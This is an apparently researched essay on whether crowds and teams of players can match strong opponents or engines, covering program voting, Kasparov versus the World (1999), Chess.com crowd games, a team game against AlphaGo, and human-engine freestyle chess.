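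In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the role of independent mistakes. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because experts who knew a fact agreed on it while the others' mistakes were spread across different wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority won't reliably cancel them.

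### Votes among programs

Board game programs are easier to test than people because they can play a thousand games under identical conditions. In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi*, Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) had three well-known programs vote on each move in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Together, the three played better than any one of them alone.

*A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010* (Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2013) reports results for a vote among four shogi programs. The vote and three of the programs each played 1,000 games against the fourth, Gekisashi, at four seconds a move. The best single program, Bonanza, won 62% of its games and the vote won 73%, a gain of about 88 Elo points. The other two programs evidently improved the vote, though they won only 36% and 37% on their own. A system built around this vote beat Ichiyo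 Shimizu, a leading female professional, in October 2010.

Weak voters can help because they aren't weak everywhere. Marcolino and colleagues illustrate this with five voters and four positions, where a tick means that the voter finds the best move:

| Voter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
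| E | | | ✓ | ✓ |

No voter is right in more than three positions, but in each position three of the five voters are right, so the majority is right every time. A group made up only of copies of voter A would still be wrong in position 2, however large it was.

They then tried it in Go on a small board, with Fuego, the strongest program in the test, and several weaker ones. Each weaker program was more likely than Fuego to find the best move in 17 to 26 of 100 sampled positions, though the difference was statistically clear in only 6 to 12. A team of different programs did 7% better against Fuego than a team of Fuego copies. Without an opening database, the two teams' results were too close to tell which was better.

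*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) proves that voting among copies of one program has a ceiling. Even with some randomness in their play, the copies share biases and choose inferior moves in a fixed share of positions, however large the team. A team whose members have independent biases approaches perfection as it grows. In the paper's experiment, again on small-board Go, 25 differently tuned versions of Fuego beat the original in 57% of games, while 25 copies of a single version won 45.9%. With two voters, both kinds of team won about 35%.

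Going from 2 to 25 varied voters added roughly 155 Elo points, or about 43 for each doubling. That is close to the roughly 50 points a person gains from doubling their thinking time, though the two figures come from different games and very different players. The varied team was still far from perfect. Jiang and colleagues point out that one bad move can lose a whole game, and that all versions of Fuego might play badly in some positions whatever their settings.

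### Split votes and changing plans

A majority can also lose a vote by splitting between moves. Suppose that 60% of players want to attack the king, but half of them would begin with a knight move and half with a bishop move. The other 40% want to trade queens, which ends the attack. The trade wins with 40% of the vote, against 30% for each attacking move, although most voters think it is a mistake.

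Voters could rank several moves instead of naming one. In the Go experiments by Jiang and colleagues, this helped only when the rankings were good. When they ranked moves by how often each program chose them in ten runs, all four voting rules that used rankings beat a simple count of first choices. When they took the rankings from each program's search statistics, the simple count did best, probably because the moves ranked below first were often poor.

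A large choice of moves also has an advantage. In *The power of teams that disagree*, Soriano Marcolino, Xu and colleagues (2015) proved in a model that a varied team performs better as the number of possible actions grows. With many ways to go wrong, mistaken voters are less likely to agree with one another. Splitting the vote therefore hurts mainly when several moves are good and the bad votes concentrate on one.

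A game also requires a sequence of votes, and the results can contradict each other. Suppose a sacrifice works only if all three of Black's possible defences fail, and a different 20% of the voters believes in each defence. If the group votes on each defence separately, it decides by 80% to 20% that each one fails, which implies that the sacrifice is sound. If it votes on the sacrifice itself, the 60% who believe in one of the defences vote against it.

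Something similar can happen from one move to the next. A crowd may vote narrowly to push a pawn in preparation for an attack, and then, after a few people change their minds or stay away, vote to defend on the other side of the board. The pawn push has then weakened the crowd's position for nothing. Perfect players wouldn't have this problem, because the best move depends only on the position, not on anyone's earlier intentions. People use plans because they can't calculate to the end, and they tend to judge a move by the plan it belongs to. The theorem about varied teams leaves this out because it treats each position as a separate problem, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is a major shortcoming for games like Go.

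### Dividing the analysis

A group can instead divide the work. Its members list the plausible moves and replies in a shared record. Each member then analyses one branch and writes down the best line and a verdict. The group works back from these verdicts to the current position, as an engine does. In 1999, some of the players in *Kasparov versus the World*, an internet game against the world champion, pooled their analysis in much this way.

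A shared record lets a group benefit from something that only one member has seen. Suppose a natural-looking move loses to a hidden reply, and each player has an independent 2% chance of spotting it. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one player spots it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. In a vote, the players who spot it would be outnumbered by about 98 to 2. With a shared record, any one of them can post the reply, and the others can play through it and see that it works.

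*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that voting can require far more agents than dividing the work for one artificial task, deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. If each agent can write out only a short calculation, the number of agents needed for a majority vote that is always right grows almost exponentially with the length of the string. If each agent instead handles a piece of the string and passes on the result, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, much as one overlooked defence can reverse the verdict on a sacrifice.

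Division of labour also lets people work on what they know best. Abreu and colleagues found that their model could beat all its simulated experts even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects. It could also link facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer alone. A chess group might similarly leave rook endings to the members who know them and rely on their verdict when analysing a middlegame that leads to one.

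The group needs a way to recognise the right answer once someone finds it. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a team of different language models had a win rate of 0.810 when a judge picked the best of their answers, but only 0.496 when the team decided by majority vote, which was no better than the rate for a team of identical models. In chess, checking a forced win is easy, but a claim that one quiet position is slightly better than another may be as hard to judge as the original move. The same problem arises when a person must choose between two engines' suggestions.

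When a group divides up the analysis, one person's wrong verdict on a critical branch can change the group's move, whereas in a vote it would count for almost nothing. Several people should therefore check each critical branch. The group will also miss a good move if nobody thinks of entering it in the shared record.

One way to estimate roughly what a group could gain by dividing its work is to treat the division as extra thinking time. When Hoki and colleagues split one shogi program's search among eight computers, it beat a single computer in at least 70% of games. That is a gain of about 147 Elo points or more from three doublings of computing power, or roughly 49 per doubling. A thousand players who divided their work perfectly would have about ten doublings' worth of extra thinking time. If the first doubling adds 50 points and each later one adds 10% less than the one before, the group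 would gain about 325 points, or about 410 if everyone had three hours a move instead of three minutes. With the 410-point gain, a group whose members were all as strong as the world's best player would score somewhere between 3% and 25% against an engine 600 to 1,000 points stronger than each of them. No such group exists, and real crowds consist mostly of much weaker players, but the estimate also leaves out whatever players gain from having different ideas.

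## Crowds against champions and against AlphaGo

Since the 1990s, several strong players have played against crowds over the internet. These games show how far a group can play above the level of its members, and what tends to go wrong when it tries. They are only indirect evidence of how close a crowd would come to an engine, because the opponent was a person in almost all of them. The fullest record comes from one of the earliest games.

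### Kasparov versus the World

On 21 June 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, began a game against the public, who chose each reply by vote. Microsoft hosted the game, which lasted four months and 62 moves. Michael Nielsen, who wrote about it as a case of mass collaboration, says about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move.

According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), each turn took two days. Microsoft posted Kasparov's move at 3 p.m. New York time, along with advice from four young coaches, and people could vote until 9 a.m. the next day. Microsoft announced the winning move at 3 p.m. that day, and Kasparov had until the following afternoon to reply.

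The coaches were Étienne Bacrot, who was 16 and already a grandmaster, Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14). The organisers discouraged them from conferring, so voters often had to choose between conflicting recommendations. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the moves the coaches recommended. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. Some strong grandmasters also contributed, including Alexander Khalifman, who won FIDE's world championship during the game. Anyone could read the board, and Kasparov used it extensively.

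Krush was the only coach who regularly took part in the discussion there. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played before. It let Kasparov win a rook for a knight and two central pawns. The move narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

### Krush's analysis tree

Krush then built a public analysis tree with help from her management company, SmartChess. It listed the plausible moves and the replies to each, with the best arguments for every line and any known refutations. The material came from the bulletin board, her own trainers and grandmasters she corresponded with. Newcomers could see which lines had already failed and work on one that was still open, so the team duplicated less analysis. Krush and the SmartChess staff edited the tree, which served as the shared record described in the previous section.

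From move 10 to move 50, the voters played Krush's recommendation every time, even when the other three coaches disagreed with it.

The arrangement helped the team at move 35. Kasparov moved his king into the corner, which was so odd that Krush wondered whether Microsoft had transmitted the move wrongly. According to the second part of her account, *Kasparov Versus the World*, the move made all but one paragraph of the team's preparation useless. Ken Regan, an international master, had emailed that paragraph the day before while following up a suggestion by Felecan. In it, he proved that a natural-looking pawn advance on the next move would lose by force. Krush and three colleagues built on his analysis through the night and found that Black was still all right.

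Getting the right moves through the vote was harder. The king move that Black needed on move 36 won only narrowly, and on move 37 a losing pawn move nearly won the vote.

The system also relied heavily on the patience of one teenager, Krush. After weeks of insults on the bulletin board, she stopped reading it, and the volunteers who maintained the analysis files gave up too. She came back after other members organised a petition, but from then on she ignored posters she found objectionable. By move 40 she was reading posts from about 20 people, and by move 50 from fewer than a dozen.

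### How the World lost the queen ending

By move 50, each side had promoted a pawn to a queen. Kasparov had one pawn left, three squares from promoting, and the World had two that were much further from promoting. The position would be a theoretical draw without the World's two pawns, so its defence consisted largely of giving them up at the right moment.

It was at this point that the voters and the analysts came apart. Krush, Regan and Hodges, in *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, go through the ending move by move, and four of the World's decisions mattered:

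| Move | Krush's choice | Winner of the vote | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | King to the corner | Pawn advance | Both draw |
| 52 | King to c1 | King to b2 | c1 draws, b2 probably loses |
| 54 | Pawn sacrifice | Pawn sacrifice | Loses; queen to d5 draws |
| 58 | Queen to f5 | Queen to e4 | Both lose, e4 much faster |

The vote on move 51 was close, and somebody calling himself "Jose Unodos" claimed to have voted repeatedly for the pawn advance. Microsoft said this was impossible. Two moves later, a New Zealander named Martin Sims used the same method to vote for a move that gave away the queen, and it received nearly 5% of the total. This share was larger than the winning margin on move 51, so multiple voting could have changed that result, though nobody has established that it did.

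On move 52, the problem was ordinary persuasion. The analysts had about 36 hours to work out a defence based on the king move to c1, and much of it came from Carter Mobley, who posted under the name "Alekhine via Ouija". But two coaches recommended b2 and a third was unavailable. The moderator, the grandmaster Danny King, argued against c1 on what Krush considered weak grounds. The website of a respected Russian grandmaster school also still recommended b2 because nobody had updated it. Krush complained that every two days the team had to find the best move and then build enough support to get it played.

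The disputed late vote came on move 58. Kasparov's move reached Krush late because of an email fault, and she had tests at school the next morning. Her recommendation missed the deadline, and Microsoft never posted it. Voters narrowly chose to move the queen to e4, which two coaches backed, although members of the bulletin board already knew that it lost quickly. Microsoft refused to rerun the vote. Furious team members then voted in large numbers to give away the queen on move 59. Microsoft threw out that result because of ballot stuffing, which it had earlier said could not happen, and played a different move. The World resigned on 22 October.

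Kasparov and the grandmaster Boris Alterman published analysis meant to show that the missing recommendation had not cost the World a draw, because White was winning anyway. *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* (Regan, 1999) refuted that analysis and concluded that queen to f5 would have drawn. Then Peter Karrer, a Swiss member of the team, computed a tablebase for these positions. It confirmed Regan's refutation in full, but it also contained two wins for White that everybody had missed. Kasparov was therefore right that White was winning, although his proof was wrong. The recommendation would only have made the win harder to find, which might still have mattered, since Kasparov and Alterman hadn't found it even after the game.

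The losing move was the pawn sacrifice on move 54, which Krush herself had recommended. Karrer's tables show that White could then force mate, though not until about move 137. In *End of The World*, the grandmaster McShane (2024) reports that queen to d5 would have drawn, according to modern engines. Later analysis suggests that Kasparov had already been winning after the crowd's mistake on move 52, but let the World back into a drawn position two moves later. Neither Kasparov nor the crowd played this ending correctly, even with a day or more for every move.

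### What engines contributed in 1999

Both sides used engines openly. The World had a group called the Computer Chess Team, a server that supplied endgame tables and the engine Crafty, and volunteers who looked up endgame positions on request. Kasparov had the program Deep Junior and several human advisers.

Such programs were good for checking short tactics but of limited use in the queen ending. When Krush tried the position at move 52 on several well-known engines, they tended to rate the wrong king move slightly higher. After the game, Regan asked how long an engine would need to find a quiet king move that was the only way to draw in one variation. Karrer gave the position to Crafty, which started with a losing move, switched to another after 22 minutes, and found a problem with that one after 50 minutes. Karrer then stopped it and guessed that finding the answer would take days, if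 not weeks. According to Nielsen, Kasparov's book on the game says that too much trust in computers probably misled the World at one point.

People thus chose most of the World's moves in the 1999 game and used computers to check them. This makes the game better evidence of how much large numbers of players help than many later games.

### Later crowds

Kasparov's game had one well-known predecessor, in which the former world champion Anatoly Karpov beat an internet crowd easily. Nielsen puts the contrast down to coordination, which was far better in 1999. Organisers have repeated the experiment many times since, with mixed results:

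| Date | Opponent | Size of crowd | Engines | How the crowd chose | Crowd's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Karpov | — | — | Vote, little coordination | Loss |
| 1999 | Kasparov | 50,000 | Both sides used them | Vote, four coaches, public analysis | Loss, 62 moves |
| 2006–07 | Arno Nickel | Over 5,000 registered by 2011 | Allowed | Vote after private team analysis | Win |
| By 2010 | Nickel, rematch | As above | Allowed | As above | Draw |
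| By 2011 | Four other strong players | As above | Allowed | As above | Two wins, two draws |
| Sept–Oct 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | 68,969 | Banned by general site rules | Vote, some coaching | Loss, 24 moves |
| Nov 2024 | Hans Niemann | 106,638 | AI suggested the moves | 30-second vote among three moves | Loss |
| Apr–May 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | 143,000 | Banned by general site rules | Vote, five coaches | Draw, 32 moves |
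| Sept–Nov 2025 | Levy Rozman | 225,054 | Banned by general site rules | Vote, two coaches | Loss, 41 moves |
| From Feb 2026 | Judit Polgar | 77,000 | Banned by general site rules | Vote, with coaching | Loss, 27 moves |

The games against Anand, Carlsen, Rozman and Polgar were played on Chess.com. The site bans engines, but the ban is hard to enforce because Chess.com can't check whether tens of thousands of voters have one open in another window. If many voters did use engines, the crowd's moves rarely show it.

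Anand's win in 2024 was the quickest. The crowd played the first new move of the opening, as it had in 1999, and Green, in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, says that both novelties were good. The crowd lost the game on move 14, when it took a pawn with its queen. The move was understandably popular, since it also defended one pawn and attacked another, but McShane calls it a superficial choice. Two less obvious moves would have been stronger. Anand brought his queen over to the crowd's king, sacrificed a rook, and mated on move 24.

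For the match against Carlsen, Chess.com went back to the 1999 model. Its *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* promised regular analysis and guidance, which the crowd had not had against Anand. The game was Chess960 (Fischer Random), so nobody could rely on memorised openings. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that the game almost ended on move 5, when 35% of the crowd voted for a move that lost a piece. The better move won by about 700 votes. After that the crowd traded pieces and defended soundly until it could draw by repeating the position. Carlsen said he had been a little better early on and then didn't get "a single chance".

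The next crowd was even bigger and played a weaker opponent, Rozman, an international master who runs the YouTube channel GothamChess. In TarjeiJS's *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, describes a "capturing fever" that no amount of discussion could stop. The coaches advised a quiet queen move on move 15 or 16, and the crowd nearly pushed a pawn, which would have given Rozman's knight a perfect square. It avoided the push on move 16 but played it on move 17. One of its best moves, on move 18, won the vote by 17 after the coaches campaigned for it. On move 21 the crowd fell into a trap, and it soon had to give up its queen.

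Polgar, the strongest woman in chess history, needed even less time. According to TarjeiJS's *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*, she had a clear advantage after seven moves and a winning position by move 15. The crowd had given up the centre in an opening she had played for decades. She found the crowd hard to rate because players rated anywhere between 400 and 2100 might make the same mistake.

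Voting can't remove errors that many voters share. If a bad capture looks natural, it collects a plurality. Random bad votes do little damage because they scatter across many moves. In 1999, Microsoft reported that 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves, and they made no difference.

Across the four recent Chess.com games, the crowd scored half a point. That score of 12.5% corresponds to a level about 340 Elo points below the average opponent, though four games are far too few for a reliable estimate. An older guess by the site was much more favorable. When Anand, then world champion, played a simultaneous display on 20 boards, more than 5,000 Chess.com members played one of the boards together and drew. Based on earlier vote games, Rensch suggested that such a crowd played at a level above 2650. But Anand was also playing 19 other boards, and a team of that strength should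 not lose to an international master at a day per move.

The headline numbers also exaggerate how many people played. *Announcing GothamChess Vs. The World Starting September 30* explains that Chess.com counts anyone who votes even once as a participant. The 143,000 people who faced Carlsen cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 a move. Rozman's 225,054 opponents cast 988,000 votes over 41 moves, or about 24,000 a move. In both games, as in 1999, only around a tenth of the crowd voted on an average move.

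Niemann played against a crowd at a technology conference in Lisbon. Voters had 30 seconds to pick one of three moves, which World Chess says an AI system supplied at "Grandmaster, Advanced, or Amateur" level. *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024) reports that Niemann won. Either the voters kept choosing the weaker suggestions or the best ones weren't very good, and the result is weak evidence about pooled judgment in both cases.

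### The Chessgames.com team

One crowd has a far better record than any of these. Members of the website Chessgames.com played six games against strong opponents between 2006 and 2011, winning three and drawing three. *How a gang of amateurs bested some of the strongest players* (Sandler, 2011), which Sandler wrote with the team, lists the opponents as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel (twice), the 2008 US champion Yury Shulman, the former world correspondence champions Gert Jan Timmerman and Mikhail Umansky, and Natalia Pogonina, one of the top women players. The site chose Nickel for the first game because he had a record of beating computers, and its co-founder expected the team to lose.

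In most of the games, each side had two or three days per move. The team discussed its plans on private forums before voting, and everyone was allowed to use engines. A member known as RandomVisitor supplied long analyses from a powerful machine, and others with engines analyzed positions for members who had none.

The score of 75% corresponds to a level about 190 rating points above the opposition. After losing the first game, Nickel thought the team had played at 2700 to 2800 on the correspondence federation's rating scale, about 200 points better than he had.

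The results can't show how much of the team's success came from its people and how much from its engines, because every idea went through both before the vote. The team points to moves that people found and engines didn't. A human found the pawn move that beat Nickel, and engines checked it later. Against Shulman, the team won with a quiet pawn move that wasn't among the computer's top ten. But a team with dozens of computers also has more engine time than an individual, and more people to decide what the engines should look at.

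The team won its first three games and drew its last three, while engines kept improving. During the game against Umansky, one member complained that "we are doing less and less thinking on our own". Better engines on both sides probably made it harder for anyone to win. The early opponents may also have underestimated the team. Shulman was shocked to learn how seriously it took the game, and Nickel approached the rematch much more carefully. Pogonina also insisted on a day per move, which left the team less time to organise itself.

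The number of people who did the work was also small. On move 10 against Pogonina, two moves tied with 164 votes each, and the software chose one at random. Even if a few other moves got votes, only hundreds of the more than 5,000 people who had registered voted. The team was weak in the opening. Members would sign up, vote for their favourite opening moves, and leave when the game went another way. For the Pogonina game, a member named Jeremy Pflasterer wrote software for a shared analysis tree that anyone could edit. This used Krush's idea again but depended less on a single editor.

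### A crowd, or a few experts with followers

Nielsen argues that the World team of 1999 played far better than any of its members could have alone, and perhaps better than anyone in history apart from Kasparov at his best. But Kasparov said he had really been playing SmartChess.

Several readers of Nielsen's essay took Kasparov's side. One of them, a tournament player named Steven, objected that a crowd's average strength is irrelevant. He argued that Kasparov plus 20 beginners who follow his advice would play like Kasparov despite their terrible average. Steven would even bet on three grandmasters rated about 2500 to beat Kasparov if they could analyse together at a move a day. Another reader, who had voted in the game with a rating a little above 1800, remembered that by move 18 only Krush's advice was still worth reading.

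The voting record mostly supports them. For 40 moves the voters followed one adviser, and the World reached a position that it could draw. When they overruled her on move 51, they made the defence harder. Their move 52 probably left them in a losing position for a while, and on move 58 they chose the quicker of two defeats without having seen her advice. Rozman's opponents ignored their coaches and lost. The nearest exception is a pawn move on move 12 against Carlsen, which demoralised the crowd's own team and pleased Carlsen until he realised that it was good.

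Still, "a few experts" leaves out how those experts joined the team. Microsoft picked four coaches, but only one became central. Neither Regan, whose paragraph rescued the team on move 35, nor Mobley was on the panel. Jonathan Speelman, an English grandmaster, suggested the World's 15th move, and Khalifman suggested its 18th. Nobody could have picked this team in advance, and it formed because the invitation was open to the whole world. Krush has denied that she and her immediate circle did it alone, and she credits people by name throughout her notes.

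The crowd seems to have been useful for recruiting analysts but poor at choosing moves. A larger crowd is more likely to include someone who sees a reply that others miss. Once that person has found it, though, thousands of voters who haven't looked at the analysis mainly add a risk that the team will play something else. The Chessgames.com team had far fewer voters than Rozman's opponents and did far better. Because it had private forums, a larger share of its voters had probably seen the analysis, though its engines also helped.

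### Five professionals against AlphaGo

The direct test of a team of people against a superhuman program was a Go game played on 26 May 2017 at a summit in Wuzhen, China. Five of the country's top professionals, all world champions, played together against AlphaGo. They were Shi Yue, Mi Yuting, Tang Weixing, Chen Yaoye and Zhou Ruiyang. The same week, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

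This was a consultation game, in which the players may talk freely. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from DeepMind's own report, says that the five had a separate board for trying out variations while they debated what to play. They had much better conditions than an internet crowd has, because all five were experts, could check an idea together on the spot, and had no outside voters to persuade.

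The team didn't have much time, however. Pandanet's *Future of Go Summit* lists a six-hour slot for the game. Ke Jie's games had a seven-hour slot, with three hours a side plus five one-minute periods, so the team probably had somewhat less than three hours. It played half of the game's 254 moves. Even with the entire six hours, the five players would have had under three minutes to analyse and agree on each move.

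The team played Black and resigned. According to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, the five players "fought very hard" but never got a real chance. DeepMind's report described their style as very balanced. That balance might be a strength, or it might mean that five people with different styles tend to settle on moves none of them objects to.

None of the players explained in detail what consulting had changed. Google (2017) quotes Shi as saying they had learned a lot from the game. Chen found the team format interesting because Go is usually an individual game, and said it required a lot of coordination and collaboration. The mood was light-hearted, and nobody seems to have expected to win.

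The five professionals should not have been expected to beat AlphaGo by consulting. Suppose that five equal players who divide their work perfectly gain as much as one player with five times as long to think. That is about 2.3 doublings of thinking time, worth a little over 100 points at the rate assumed earlier for chess. If AlphaGo was 600 points stronger than each of them, the team would have scored about 6%. That rate may not hold in Go, and nobody knows how large the gap really was. But a single defeat is weak evidence about whether consulting helped. It makes only a very large effect unlikely, such as one that brought the five professionals to AlphaGo's level or above. Go also has no equivalent of the draw that Carlsen's opponents aimed for, so a team that plays a bit better than usual can still score nothing.

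### What numbers bought

Only the 1999 game allows even a rough estimate. By Steven's figures, Krush was rated 300 to 400 points below Kasparov and Khalifman about 150 below. Kasparov should have scored about 88% against Krush and 70% against Khalifman in ordinary games. Both sides had about a day to think for each move, so extra time doesn't explain why the World did so well, although a slow game may suit some players more than others. Kasparov also had help and could read the World's plans, which makes its resistance more impressive.

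If the team played at Kasparov's level, then working together made it about 150 points stronger than its best regular analyst, Khalifman, 300 to 400 points stronger than its organiser, and probably well over 1,000 points stronger than a typical voter. But the team lost, and a player 150 points weaker than Kasparov will sometimes hold a drawn position for 50 moves. The true gain over Khalifman could therefore have been close to zero, and the game supports a gain of about 150 points at most.

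A crowd like that of 1999 would then do about as well against an engine as the best individual player with the same time to think. The rough estimate for such a player, with three hours per move, was a score of 1% to 11%. If the regular analysts were all as strong as the world champion, and teamwork added the full 150 points, the score would rise to between 3% and 22%. Treating a thousand people as extra search time gave a similar range, 3% to 25%, but the agreement is partly luck, and both estimates use the same guesses about the size of the gap and the value of time.

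## Teams of people and engines within a few hours

A person with an engine can leave the calculation to it, but helps only if they can improve on the moves it would have played alone. Engines spend most of their search on moves they already rate highly, so a person can help by entering a move the engine has rejected and letting it search from there. Someone running two engines can choose between them when they recommend different moves. Occasionally a person recognises that an evaluation is wrong, as in a fortress. All this takes time, and a game that lasts a few hours allows only about one to three minutes per move.

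### A weaker player choosing between two programs

The German mathematician Ingo Althöfer tried the simplest version of such a team in 1985. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) starts from a 1984 match in which the international master David Levy kept the position closed and waited while Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, weakened its own position with aimless moves. Programs of that time calculated short variations well but did not follow a long-term plan. Althöfer thought a person could supply one by choosing among moves that programs had already checked for tactical errors.

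He called the arrangement 3-Hirn, or "triple brain". Two different programs each propose a move. If they agree, the team has to play it. If they disagree, the person must pick one of the two. Two programs of equal strength typically disagreed in about 40% of positions, so the person had around 16 choices to make in a 40-move game.

In the first trial of 3-Hirn, Althöfer chose between the moves of two programs, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, both rated about 1500. The opponents were eight club players with two hours each for 40 moves. 3-Hirn won 7 games and lost 13. If the club players averaged 1800, that 35% score corresponds to a rating of about 1690, nearly 200 points above either program. Althöfer himself was rated between 1900 and 2000, so at this stage he was stronger than both programs.

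The programs soon became stronger players than Althöfer. By the end of 1996, the best one he had used was rated above 2400, and 3-Hirn still played better than its programs. In 1992, 3-Hirn beat Zugzwang, a program running on 256 processors, by 7½–2½, mainly because Althöfer steered for quiet positions. Chess Programming Wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* lists a 1997 report that 3-Hirn beat the grandmaster Timoshchenko. In a version called List-3-Hirn, each program listed several moves instead of one. Althöfer (1998) reports that this version beat Artur Yusupov, then one of the leading grandmasters, by 5–3 in games in which the pieces' starting squares were shuffled.

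Althöfer (2000) wrote that an amateur could improve the play of much stronger programs by "more than a class", and a class in chess is normally 200 rating points. *Intelligent Game Play by Robots* (Althöfer, 2015) puts the gain at 200 points over a wide range of programs and opponents.

Althöfer (2016), in *Computer-Aided Go*, adds that the gain doesn't depend on how well the person plays. His own experiments hardly test this, because he made the choices himself in about 130 games and his strength changed little. They are better evidence that the person can be much weaker than the programs, though how much weaker is uncertain because his rating and the programs' ratings came from different lists.

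In 1988 Althöfer tested whether mixing two programs makes a stronger player regardless of who chooses between them, by letting a coin decide. The mixture was no stronger than its members. In 16-game matches, it drew 8–8 with one program and beat the other 8½–7½.

One game from 1994 shows how little the person had to do. 3-Hirn had got into a bad position against the program Schach 3.0. Althöfer chose small advances of the same pawn on moves 30 and 35, which prepared counterplay near the opposing king. On move 42 the opponent retreated a knight to the wrong square, after which any average program could have won from 3-Hirn's side. Althöfer thought most programs playing alone would have lost the game.

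Knowing the programs mattered at least as much as chess skill. In a 1996 tournament, Althöfer used M-Chess, which he hadn't practised with, and did terribly because he couldn't interpret its evaluations. He also learned not to choose evenly between programs, and in some games he took the same program's move every time they disagreed.

The approach had mixed results in Go. In the winter of 2014–15, Manja Marz, a leading German player, teamed up with the program CrazyStone, which was about as strong as she was. She chose the moves freely but could see the program's full analysis. They won two of three games against an amateur rated about 100 points above her. Then they lost narrowly to a stronger amateur, and clearly to a professional who gave them three extra stones at the start. Althöfer concluded that reading such an analysis screen properly takes a lot of experience.

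### Advanced chess and the first freestyle tournament

In 1998, Kasparov brought the idea to top-level chess in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a computer with an engine and a database beside the board, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. The six games ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier without computers. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. That is plausible, but six games are weak evidence, and engines didn't make all players equal. The following year in León, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 under similar rules.

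In the León matches, which continued until 2002, both players had an engine. No engine played alone, so the matches can't show whether a grandmaster with an engine is better than the engine by itself.

Freestyle tournaments made that comparison possible. Althöfer and his student Timo Klaustermeyer introduced the format in 2004. Each team had one captain, who could use any help, including other players, books, databases and programs. Engines could also enter without a human partner. The largest series was the PAL/CSS tournaments, eight events held online between 2005 and 2008. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for them, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* organised them. Time limits for each side ranged from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. In a 60-move game, that is an average of 75 seconds to two minutes per move.

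Engines without human partners did badly at the first event, in 2005. Hydra, a purpose-built machine that could examine 200 million positions a second by that June, failed to reach the quarter-finals. It was strong enough to beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½ in a match the same month, though it had also lost two correspondence games to Arno Nickel.

In ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), Nickel says all the engines playing without human advice got into trouble, including Shredder, Fritz and Junior on strong hardware. He thought this probably wouldn't have happened with 15 minutes a side, but with an hour each, people had time to use what they knew about chess.

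Nickel also argued that Hydra's speed didn't matter in quiet positions, because a machine that has "got the wrong idea" doesn't correct it by calculating more deeply. His own tournament game against Hydra fits this. He built a fortress, and Hydra attacked it without success until they agreed to a draw after 102 moves. But Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who used an engine, didn't reach the quarter-finals either.

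The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as "ZackS". Their own chess ratings were about 1700 and 1400. They used three ordinary computers and several engines, and in the final they beat a team led by a grandmaster.

### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov drew a general lesson from this result in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. People who write about working with AI have quoted the claim ever since.

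The 2005 tournament is weak evidence for it. If all eight quarter-finalists had been equally strong, the amateurs would still have had a one-in-eight chance of winning. They also had three computers, so some of the success credited to their process may have come from extra computing power. And nobody had defined a good process beforehand. If we judge a team's process by its result, we will conclude that every surprising winner had a good one.

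Althöfer's experiments are better evidence for the first half of the claim. He fixed the process in advance, used it for more than a decade, and regularly got better results than the programs would have alone. Although the process was only a choice between two moves, it added around 200 points.

*Modeling the Centaur* describes the best evidence for the second half, a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch. They compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence. They suggested that skills such as data analysis and configuring the machine mattered instead. This agrees with Kasparov in that being a strong player didn't guarantee success. However, a player's result in one or two freestyle events depends heavily on luck, which would tend to hide a modest advantage for stronger players.

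*Modeling the Centaur* also says that a team of human and machine consistently took first place in the eight PAL/CSS events. But if most of the entrants were teams, a team would usually have won even if the people added nothing. The results of all the entrants, not just the winners, would better show how much the people helped.

### Regan's comparison of 850 performances

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who helped the World team in 1999, made such a comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He judged the moves rather than the results. A "performance" was normally one entrant's play in one event, and it had to include at least 100 moves. Regan compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines alone from the same years. Half of the engine performances came from international computer championships. For the other half, he took long matches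 run by CEGT, the group behind one of the engine rating lists, and divided them into ten-game segments.

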